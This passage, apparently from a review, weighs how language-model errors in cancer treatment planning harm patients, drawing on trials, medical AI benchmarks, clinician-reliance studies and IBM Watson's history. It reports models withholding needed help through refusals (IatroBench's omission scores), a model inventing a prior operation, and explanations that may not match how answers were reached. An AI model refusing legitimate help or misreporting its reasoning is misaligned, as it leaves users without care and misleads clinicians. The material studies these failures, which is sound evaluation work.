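A simplified rule for triple-negative tumours might say "surgery first if the tumour is 2 cm or less and the nodes are clear". A model that reads "and" as "or" still gives the right answer for patients who meet both conditions or neither, so a test made up of clear-cut cases would never expose the mistake. But it wrongly sends patients who meet only one condition to surgery first. A woman with a 3 cm tumour and clear nodes, for example, would have qualified for KEYNOTE-522, so she stands to lose as much as the woman whose nodes the model ignored.

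The same error can cause over-treatment. Trastuzumab deruxtecan, an antibody that carries a chemotherapy drug to HER2-positive cells, is an option after surgery if the tumour was HER2-positive and some invasive cancer survived the drugs given before surgery. If "or" replaces "and" in that rule, women with no cancer left would get the drug too. HOPA's *HER2+ Early-Stage Breast Cancer*, an article for US cancer pharmacists, reports that the drug caused inflammation or scarring of the lungs in 9.6% of 806 trial patients, two of whom died. Patients with residual cancer have good reason to accept that risk, but no trial result suggests that patients with no cancer left do.

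### Treatments in the wrong order

If a patient who should have had drugs before surgery goes straight to surgery, the mistake can't be reversed. Once the tumour is removed, her doctors can't see whether some of it would have survived the first drugs, so they lose the chance to switch to a stronger one if it did.

By a rough calculation, operating first on patients with HER2-positive disease who should have had drugs first lowers their three-year survival free of invasive disease by about 5 percentage points. In a recent trial, 56% of patients on an older drug combination had no invasive cancer left at surgery, and the other 44% had residual cancer. In the KATHERINE trial, switching patients with residual cancer from trastuzumab to trastuzumab emtansine raised three-year survival free of invasive disease from 77% to 88.3%. A gain of 11.3 points for 44% of patients averages about 5 points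 across the whole group. The two trials enrolled different patients, so the real figure could be a few points higher or lower.

In KEYNOTE-522, the 7.9-point survival gain for triple-negative tumours came from the whole pembrolizumab course, with doses before and after surgery. The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) notes that the trial was not designed to separate the effects of the two. Pembrolizumab given only after surgery might recover some of the benefit, but KEYNOTE-522 can't show how much.

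Models can recommend treatments in the wrong order. In *When AI joins the table*, Dehdab, Afat and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the referral letters of 138 patients with soft tissue sarcoma, a cancer for which the order of surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy also matters. Two specialists judged the model's order inappropriate for 32 patients (23%) and its choice of treatments clearly wrong for 16. In one case, the model invented a previous operation and so recommended radiotherapy after surgery instead of before it. The researchers ran all the cases in a single chat, so details from one patient might have affected the answer for another.

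### A plan left unchanged after a new pathology result

When a pathologist finds residual HER2-positive cancer after drug treatment, a model that recommends continuing trastuzumab would deny the patient the 11.3-point gain seen with trastuzumab emtansine in KATHERINE. For high-risk patients, trastuzumab deruxtecan has since done better. In DESTINY-Breast05, which enrolled 1,635 such patients with residual cancer, 92.4% of those on trastuzumab deruxtecan were alive and free of invasive disease at three years, against 83.7% on trastuzumab emtansine. The two gains can't be added together, because DESTINY-Breast05 enrolled sicker patients, but a high-risk patient who stays on trastuzumab probably loses more than 8.7 points.

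The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) approved trastuzumab deruxtecan for this use on 15 May 2026. It also approved the drug before surgery for stage II and III disease, followed by a taxane (a type of chemotherapy), trastuzumab and pertuzumab. This sequence raised the share of patients with no invasive cancer left at surgery to 67.3%, from 56.3% with the older combination, but the trial was too small to test whether patients live longer. HOPA still considers trastuzumab emtansine appropriate for lower-risk patients with little residual cancer. A model with knowledge from 2025 would therefore give some patients an acceptable answer and others an outdated one, and a benchmark with a 2025 answer key would mark both as correct.

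A gene score can also arrive after the first plan. TAILORx assigned node-negative women with scores of 11 to 25 to hormone therapy with or without chemotherapy. The ASCO Post gives the results after 12 years:

| | Hormone therapy alone | With chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Alive, with no recurrence or second cancer | 76.8% | 77.4% |
| No distant recurrence | 92.6% | 92.8% |
| Alive | 89.8% | 89.8% |

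A model that keeps chemotherapy in the plan after such a score exposes most of these women to side effects with almost no benefit. Some younger women are an exception. PracticeUpdate's *Longer-Term Follow-Up Confirms Many With Early-Stage Breast Cancer Can Skip Chemotherapy* reports that among women aged 50 and under with scores of 21 to 25, 82.4% of those who had chemotherapy met the first measure in the table, about seven percentage points more than among those who did not.

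TAILORx can't show how much harm a model does by omitting chemotherapy after a high score, because the trial assigned chemotherapy to every woman who scored 26 or more and so had no comparison group. Even with chemotherapy, about 19% of these women had a distant recurrence within 12 years.

### What needless treatment costs

Over-treatment rarely shows up in survival figures, but its side effects are common. In KEYNOTE-522, 73.3% of patients on chemotherapy and placebo had severe, life-threatening or fatal side effects that doctors attributed to treatment, compared with 77.1% of those on chemotherapy and pembrolizumab. The difference was greater for immune reactions of that severity, which affected 13.0% of patients on pembrolizumab and 1.5% of those on placebo. Pembrolizumab can also cause lasting damage, and 15.1% of patients who received it developed an underactive thyroid.

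For every 100 patients like those in the trial, pembrolizumab meant that about eight more were alive at seven years and 11 or 12 more had a severe immune reaction. Most patients would accept that trade-off. Guidelines usually advise no chemotherapy for a woman with a 0.4 cm, node-negative triple-negative tumour. She would face the same risk of a severe immune reaction with far less to gain.

These rates come from an intensive four-drug chemotherapy regimen. Milder regimens, such as the weekly paclitaxel given for small HER2-positive tumours, should cause fewer severe side effects, so over-treatment errors also differ in how much harm they cause.

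### The errors compared

The table shows how each error could affect a patient, with the size of each harm taken from the trials above. No study has measured how often clinicians notice these errors, so the column on detection is a judgement based on whether something in the record explicitly contradicts the plan.

| Error | Direction | Can doctors reverse it? | Would a clinician notice? | Size of harm |
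|---|---|---|---|---|
| HER2-positive read as negative | Under-treatment | Partly, with a late start | Probably, from the pathology report | 6.4 more breast cancer deaths per 100 at ten years |
| HER2-negative read as positive | Over-treatment | Mostly, by stopping | Probably, from the pathology report | Heart damage and chemotherapy side effects, no expected benefit |
| Size threshold reversed, 3 cm HER2-positive tumour | Under-treatment | Partly, with a late start | Probably, because the plan looks odd | At least 5.7 more recurrences per 100 at five years |
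| Size threshold reversed, 0.4 cm HER2-positive tumour | Over-treatment | Mostly, by stopping | Perhaps not | Side effects, benefit unproven |
| Nodes ignored, 1.5 cm triple-negative tumour | Under-treatment | Not after surgery | Perhaps not | About 8 fewer alive per 100 at seven years |
| Nodes ignored, hormone receptors, before menopause | Under-treatment | For a limited time after surgery | Perhaps not | About 5 more recurrences, new cancers or deaths per 100 at five years |
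| "And" read as "or", 3 cm triple-negative tumour, clear nodes | Under-treatment | Not after surgery | Perhaps not | About 8 fewer alive per 100 at seven years |
| Surgery before drugs, HER2-positive | Under-treatment | No | Perhaps not, since surgery first is common | Roughly 5 more recurrences, new cancers or deaths per 100 at three years |
| Drug not changed after residual HER2-positive cancer | Under-treatment | Yes, if caught soon | Only if someone reviews the plan | 9 to 11 more recurrences, new cancers or deaths per 100 at three years |
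| Chemotherapy kept after a low gene score, after menopause | Over-treatment | Only the remaining doses | Probably, if the score is in view | Side effects, no gain in survival |

Starting trastuzumab late reverses only part of the harm because the drug reduces recurrences most in the early years. Bradley and colleagues found that it cut recurrences by 47% in the first two years after patients entered the trials, but by 20% in years five to nine.

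The errors that are hardest to reverse are often difficult to notice. For example, a model may recommend surgery followed by chemotherapy for a patient who should have chemotherapy first. That order is normal for many patients, so a busy doctor has no obvious reason to question it. By the time the pathologist reports on the lymph nodes, it is too late to give the drugs before surgery.

### Why a rare error can matter more than a common one

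The expected harm from an error depends on more than how often the model makes it:

```
expected harm = patients affected × chance nobody catches the error
                × extra risk per patient × weight given to the outcome
```

Suppose two models each plan treatment for 1,000 women. Model A wrongly omits chemotherapy for 30 premenopausal women with involved nodes and low gene scores. Model B wrongly omits pembrolizumab for 10 women with triple-negative tumours. Neither makes any other mistakes.

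| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans | 30 | 10 |
| Benchmark score | 97% | 99% |
| Survival lost per affected patient | 1.3 points at five years | 7.9 points at seven years |
| Expected extra deaths | 0.39 | 0.79 |

A benchmark that counts every mistake equally ranks Model B first, although its mistakes are expected to cause about twice as many deaths as Model A's. The ranking by harm isn't certain. The two models would be expected to cause about the same number of deaths if the survival gap for Model A's patients grew from 1.3 to 2.6 points with longer follow-up, or if doctors caught half of Model B's mistakes and none of Model A's.

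Both models in this example under-treat, so their harms can both be counted in extra cancer deaths. Suppose a third model recommends chemotherapy for 50 women past menopause who don't need it, and they receive it. This may cause no extra cancer deaths but many severe side effects. To rank this model against the other two, someone has to decide how many severe side effects are as bad as one death, and patients differ on that.

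### Scales for grading harm

Medicine already has scales for grading harm. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes several, including one from the World Health Organization (WHO) that runs from no harm through mild, moderate and severe harm to death. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians applied the WHO scale to 259 deliberately wrong next steps for patients with various illnesses and considered only 13 harmless.

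These grades work better for harm that has occurred than for a risk of harm. Most patients who miss trastuzumab come to no harm because they would not have relapsed even without it, but a few die who would have lived had they received it. A rater could justify grading the omission as "none", the most likely outcome, or "death", the worst one. For breast cancer, a benchmark could avoid this choice by using the absolute differences in outcomes from trials, where available.

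*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that grades actions by harm. Its 100 cases span 10 specialties and are based on questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. Three physicians per case rated every plausible action, 4,249 in all, from 1 (seriously harmful to do) to 9 (seriously harmful to leave out). An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

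The main models tested made a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have been severely harmful in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was safer than no advice. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Some of them may be artefacts, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up.

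The specialties did not include solid tumours, but one allergy case concerned cancer treatment. A woman with advanced melanoma wanted to continue the immunotherapy drug nivolumab after a severe reaction to it, with unstable blood pressure. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and consulting her oncologist and an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to reduce the reaction.

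Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe errors in the ratio 1:8:24, so a model with 20 mild errors scores better than one with a single severe error. With equal weights, it would score far worse. Wu and colleagues tried many sets of weights and chose from those for which small changes barely altered the ranking of models, rather than deriving the ratio from patients' outcomes. Stable rankings are useful, but they don't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

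### Harm from what a model leaves out

Most safety tests check for dangerous statements, so a model can do well on them by saying little. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scores two kinds of harm separately. It scores commission harm, which covers dangerous advice, from 0 to 3, and omission harm from 0 (the answer gives the user a workable way forward) to 4 (the model refuses to engage). It also weights each of its 60 scenarios by urgency, from 1 where caution is correct to 4 for most emergencies.

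| Model | Commission harm (0–3) | Omission harm (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.09 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.60 | 2.28 |
| Mistral Large | 0.61 | 0.86 |

Llama 4 and Mistral Large would appear equally safe if only commission were measured, although Llama 4 left out far more of what users needed. GPT-5.2 has the best commission score but the second-worst omission score. Its poor omission score is partly due to a technical failure, because 18 of its 125 answers were blank and received the maximum score for omission. Without those answers, its omission score falls to 0.64, the lowest of any model.

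The omission scores depend heavily on who grades the answers. Claude Opus 4.6, itself one of the models tested, produced the scores in the table using a detailed checklist. A second grader, Gemini 3 Flash, used a simpler scale and found no omission harm in 477 of the 551 answers (87%) in which Claude had found some. Two physicians who used the simpler scale agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Gringras concludes that the simpler scale is flawed because a refusal that refers the user elsewhere counts as nearly harmless. Claude could also have been too strict, but the physicians and Claude scored only seven of the same answers, too few to settle the matter.

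Gringras also chose scenarios in which safety training was likely to make models hold back, such as a patient who is about to run out of a sedative and asks how to taper it. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models omit cancer treatment, but they do show why a benchmark needs separate scores for omissions and unsafe advice. Reducing omissions can increase unsafe advice, as in the Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark, where the more decisive models made more unsafe commitments.

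### Missing and wrong decisions in cancer care

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark, make a similar distinction in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*. They used real records, spanning first tests to follow-up, from 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose. At each stage, they gave 30 models only the information doctors had at that point, and a language model checked the answers against criteria written for that patient.

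An unmet criterion counts as an omission if the answer leaves out something it needed, such as chemotherapy alongside radiotherapy, and as an error if the answer gets something wrong, such as calling a harmless node cancerous. For criteria about decisions, the table gives the share that fell into each group across all 30 models.

| Stage of care | Omissions | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| First tests | 33.4% | 0.3% |
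| Diagnosis | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Staging | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Treatment | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| Side effects | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Follow-up | 30.4% | 1.0% |

The models seldom chose a wrong treatment but often left out part of the right one. At staging, they nearly always gave an answer, but about half of those answers were wrong. The test started each step from the real record, so a model's staging mistakes didn't carry over into its treatment plan. If the model worked alone, they would carry over and could cause treatment errors that this test doesn't count.

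The two counts also have different remedies. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the standard question with a vague one, decision scores fell for all 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points. A detailed checklist raised them for 28 models, so some omissions occur because nobody asked for the missing item. But the checklist left most staging scores unchanged and led 28 models to make more claims that the record didn't support.

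Neither count measures severity, so a missing hearing test and missing chemotherapy each count as one omission. Averages can also hide serious lapses. One version of Qwen3.6-27B averaged 95.1 out of 100 for safety at the treatment stage, yet it broke at least one safety requirement in 26.6% of cases. Cases had between four and five safety criteria on average, so one violation lowers a case's score by about 20 points. That changes the overall average very little, even though the violation may be what matters for the patient.

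### A right recommendation with a wrong reason

In the study of 72 Brazilian patients, the most common problem an oncologist found was a correct recommendation with a wrong reason. This doesn't directly harm the patient, who still gets the right treatment, but the same reasoning could lead to the wrong treatment for a later patient.

Suppose a model recommends chemotherapy and pembrolizumab before surgery for a woman with a 3 cm, node-negative triple-negative tumour, and explains that triple-negative tumours need this treatment. The plan is right, but the explanation leaves out the tumour's size. A model that applied the same reasoning to a woman with a 0.4 cm tumour and clear nodes would recommend the same regimen, although guidelines usually advise no chemotherapy in such cases. The regimen caused severe side effects in about three quarters of trial patients.

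A bad explanation doesn't prove that the next plan will be wrong. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so it could have used the tumour's size without mentioning it. Changing the size to 0.4 cm and asking again would help show whether it did. If the plan changes correctly, the fault probably lies in the explanation, which could still mislead a doctor who relies on it for another patient. If the plan stays the same, the model has a treatment error that didn't affect the first patient's plan. Benchmark designers could therefore give the original answer full marks for treatment and use the incorrect reason in its explanation to choose which fact to change next.

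## Trials, use in clinics and requirements before release

A model's mistake harms a patient only if a clinician acts on it. Studies of models in clinical use therefore test whether doctors make better decisions with the model's advice and whether they reject it when it is wrong. Few of these studies cover cancer treatment, and those that do measure the quality of treatment plans, not patient survival.

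### A tumour board that saw the advice afterwards

Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, ran two small models, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss-20b, on an ordinary laptop at a German university hospital, so patients' data stayed inside the hospital. The tumour board discussed 17 patients with head and neck cancer as usual and saw the models' recommendations only after deciding each case.

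The board amended one of its 17 recommendations, adding an examination after Gemma flagged an incidental finding on a scan that nobody had followed up. With so few patients, the true rate of such changes could be anywhere from almost 0% to 29%.

Gemma matched the board's decision on whether to aim for a cure in 16 of 17 cases (94%), and gpt-oss did so in 10 (59%). The board aimed for a cure in 15 cases, so a program that always answered "cure" would have scored 88%. The gpt-oss score was low because the model gave no clear recommendation for seven patients and called for more tests. It brought up a PET-CT scan for 13 of the 17 patients, while the board recommended one for a single patient. Gemma's first-choice treatment matched the board's for six patients, and gpt-oss's matched for seven.

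Board members judged Gemma's advice potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings, against 17% for gpt-oss, although Gemma agreed more often about cure. The models left out treatment after surgery for some patients with risk factors and recommended it for some without them. In one case, a model mistook tissue sampling for surgery to remove the tumour.

The ethics committee required the board to decide before seeing the models' advice, and allowed it to change a decision only if a model's output revealed something the board had overlooked or misjudged. This protected the patients, but it also means the study can't show what the board would have done if it had seen hazardous advice before deciding.

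### Doctors planning treatment with and without a system

*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison in cancer, and it used written cases. In it, 250 physicians from 98 Chinese institutions each wrote plans for nine lung cancer cases, three unaided, three with reference material and three with MedGPT Clinical Explorer, a language model system that lists possible treatments and the conditions each depends on. Specialists had drawn up six requirements per case, and each plan was scored from 0 to 100 on how well it met them.

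Physicians' plans averaged 53.4 without help, 61.1 with reference material and 66.3 with the system. About three fifths of the gain came with reference material alone. The system by itself scored 19 points higher than the physicians who used it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes randomised trials in diagnosis and patient management in which doctors using a model likewise did no better than the model alone.

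These scores call for caution because language models assigned them and several of the researchers work for Medlinker, the company that developed the system. When Wang and colleagues deleted relevant content from 36 texts, the score fell in 20 cases but rose in 15, so a missing step may not lower the score. They also didn't record which suggestions the physicians accepted or rejected.

A smaller experiment in the same study changed the conditions of 16 cases to make 48 new scenarios. The system's plan met all six requirements for coherence in 13 of them. In another 12, the plan had a clear gap, usually in the prerequisites for a treatment, the order of treatments or the fallback. The other 23 needed a clinician's review. So a system can write a thorough plan for the original case but handle a changed fact badly.

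Better treatment plans may not measurably improve outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinicians in Kenya, who treated 9,691 patients, to work with or without a language model. Clinicians with the model wrote better plans, but ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

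An effect would be harder to detect in a cancer trial, because the harm from a wrong plan can take years to appear and may affect few patients. Suppose a model wrongly leaves out pembrolizumab for 3% of women with triple-negative tumours and nobody notices. In KEYNOTE-522, seven-year survival was 7.9 percentage points lower without the drug, so survival across all the women would fall by about 0.24 points, from roughly 85%. A trial would need roughly 350,000 women in each group and seven years of follow-up to detect that drop with the usual 80% power. Rare, serious errors therefore have to be found before release, with tests designed to detect them.

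### Whether clinicians catch the mistakes

The clearest evidence comes from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered exam-style questions, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

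What they did depended on whether they thought a cited source supported the model's answer.

| Situation | A source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The sources may not have caused all of this difference, since a physician who already found an answer convincing might have judged its source more favourably. The numbers in the second row are also small. But in cancer care, a model that overlooks cancer in a patient's lymph nodes could support its plan with a genuine guideline passage about node-negative tumours, which wouldn't apply to that patient.

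Training and experience do not fully protect clinicians from AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT answers with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse about diagnoses than those who could consult error-free answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists in which the most experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%.

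These experiments used written cases or simulated advice, and doctors may take more care with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real consultations, found no sign that doctors had copied the model's assessments into their notes. That is mildly reassuring, although the doctors may just have made little use of the model. None of these studies planted errors in treatment plans to see whether oncologists would find them, which would be the most relevant experiment here.

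### IBM Watson for Oncology

IBM began selling Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, to hospitals in the mid-2010s, before anyone had tested it properly. It sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Unlike today's language models, it gave recommendations determined by specialists at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, found that these doctors entered their own preferences even where the evidence was weak. Watson didn't learn from whether patients lived or died. IBM had run no clinical trial, and according to a South Korean researcher, regulators in South Korea and the United States didn't require one.

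A year later, STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) described slides by Andrew Norden, then a senior IBM health executive. According to the slides, one or two doctors had trained Watson for each type of cancer, using hypothetical patients, 635 for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer. Norden reported that customers and IBM specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning about fatal bleeding.

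Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed this case came from system testing, not a real patient. STAT found no mention in the slides of anyone harmed, but IBM had published no study of outcomes for patients whose doctors used Watson, so it remains unclear whether any were harmed.

Most published studies measured concordance instead. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) found that tumour boards' choices fell into Watson's top two categories for 81.5% of 1,807 patients. In a slightly larger set of studies, agreement was 52.7% when only the "recommended" category counted. Norden had told IBM that its concordance studies were "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

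Agreement was also higher when the treatment choice was clearer. In a Chinese study listed in *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, Watson and doctors agreed on chemotherapy after breast surgery for 51% of patients with stage I cancer and 92% of those with stage III, nearly all of whom need it.

*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) tested oncologists with and without Watson on the records of 88 women with breast cancer. Breast cancer specialists changed 6% of their decisions after seeing Watson's options. Oncologists who mainly treated other cancers changed 39%, and the share of their choices that Watson rated acceptable rose from 75.5% to 95.3%.

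The specialists' own choices matched options that Watson rated acceptable 88% of the time, so most of those changes were probably improvements. But the score counts any move towards Watson's recommendations as an improvement, even when Watson was wrong. For an 85-year-old with five involved nodes, Watson recommended hormone therapy alone, while all three specialists chose chemotherapy. For a woman with a HER2-positive recurrence, Watson again recommended hormone therapy, while two specialists chose trastuzumab with chemotherapy. A less experienced oncologist who switched to Watson's plan for either woman would have raised the score. IBM employees co-authored the study.

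The same few doctors invented Watson's hypothetical patients and supplied the answers, so nothing in the process could reveal that their preferences differed from guidelines or from practice abroad. A Danish hospital that compared Watson with its own doctors found 33% agreement and didn't buy the system. Relying on the same doctors for both tasks was a bigger problem than using hypothetical patients, although Watson's history is sometimes told as a warning against them. Hypothetical patients can still expose errors, and if Memorial Sloan Kettering is right about the bevacizumab case, one did. They are useful for tests when the correct answers come from a stated rule or from independent experts, but they can't show how a system performs with real records, local drug supplies or a guideline that changed last month.

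### What regulators and oncology societies ask for

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it does not analyse medical images or signals, works from ordinary medical information, and advises a health professional who can independently review the basis for its advice. In its September 2022 guidance on these conditions, the FDA treated software that gives one specific treatment recommendation as a device. The January 2026 revision is more lenient when only one option is clinically appropriate. Software that shows an oncologist a plan and the guideline behind it may therefore reach hospitals without FDA review.

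The exemption assumes that a doctor who can check the advice will check it well. Chanda and colleagues give reason to doubt that, as does the Brazilian study in which an oncologist needed over 90 minutes to check each answer.

The European Union is stricter. Its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, covers software that its maker intends for treatment decisions. Such software is at least class IIa, so an outside body must assess it. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. It would be hard to argue that software that selects cancer treatment belongs only in class IIa. A general chatbot whose maker doesn't intend it for medical use falls outside these rules, even if oncologists consult it.

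The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, classes medical AI that needs outside assessment as high-risk. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust. These duties were originally set to apply from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to August 2028 at the latest.

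Oncology societies have so far issued principles. ASCO's 2024 principles include transparency, accountability and human oversight. In its 2025 guidance on language models, ESMO separates tools for patients, tools for clinicians and systems that run in the background of hospital records. For clinicians' tools, ESMO asks for validation and leaves responsibility for the decision with the doctor.

These laws and principles call for evidence in general terms, without prescribing counterfactual questions or tests against written-out rules. A developer could still submit results from either as evidence of accuracy and robustness.

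### A staged sequence of tests

The evidence would support a sequence that starts with cheap tests that have exact answers and ends beside clinicians.

| Stage | What happens | Error it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rules | The model applies a short written guideline to every kind of patient it covers | Misapplying a rule, such as reading "and" as "or" |
| Full guideline | The model gets checked facts, with and without the guideline's text | Not knowing a rule, or using the wrong section |
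| One changed fact | Researchers compare edits that should change the plan with edits and rewordings that shouldn't | Ignoring a deciding fact, or reacting to an irrelevant one |
| Past records | The model plans from full records, and several oncologists plan independently | Misreading the record, or leaving out part of the treatment |
| Planted errors | Oncologists plan treatment with advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong | Mistakes that clinicians fail to catch |
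| Silent running | The model plans for new patients, and their doctors don't see the result | Failures on incomplete referrals or after a guideline changes |

A model that passes one stage still has to be tested at the next. Phi-3 mini learned to answer one question about the simplified guideline almost perfectly but failed a related one, and small models that could apply a rule to a list of facts often misread the record. Failing an early stage is more conclusive than passing it, because a model that can't follow four stated facts shouldn't be used on a full record. From the second stage on, evaluators should weight errors by the harm they could cause.

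Researchers can include as many patients of rare kinds as they like in the first three stages, but not in silent running. If a model made no serious errors in 17 patients, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 16%. After 300 patients without a serious error, the upper limit would be about 1%, but the order of treatment might have depended only on the lymph nodes in just a few of those patients.

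Marking the explanations needs a separate method. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, September 2026) includes a scale for causal claims. An answer gets 1 if an incorrect or unsupported causal claim distorts its conclusion, and 5 if the claim is precise and no stronger than the evidence permits. An answer that confuses an association with a treatment effect gets 2. A model would make this mistake if it justified chemotherapy for a 0.8 cm tumour by pointing out that treated patients in a registry lived longer.

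Jiang and colleagues' rubric gives no extra credit for a counterfactual claim that the case doesn't call for. It flags safety-critical errors separately, and high scores elsewhere can't cancel that flag. They haven't yet tested whether different raters would give the same scores. Since they too warn that an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, the rubric would work best when applied to the model's answers both before and after a fact in the case is changed.

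Running a model silently raises an ethical problem, because hiding its output could harm the patient if that output points to an unchecked finding, as Gemma's did. Someone outside the treating team would have to promptly read the cases where the model and the doctors disagree and pass on anything urgent. After the silent stage, a hospital could run a randomised trial comparing the German board's order, in which the doctors decide first and then look at the model's plan, with showing them the plan from the start. Each new version of the model or the guideline would have to repeat the early stages, which a program can mark in minutes.
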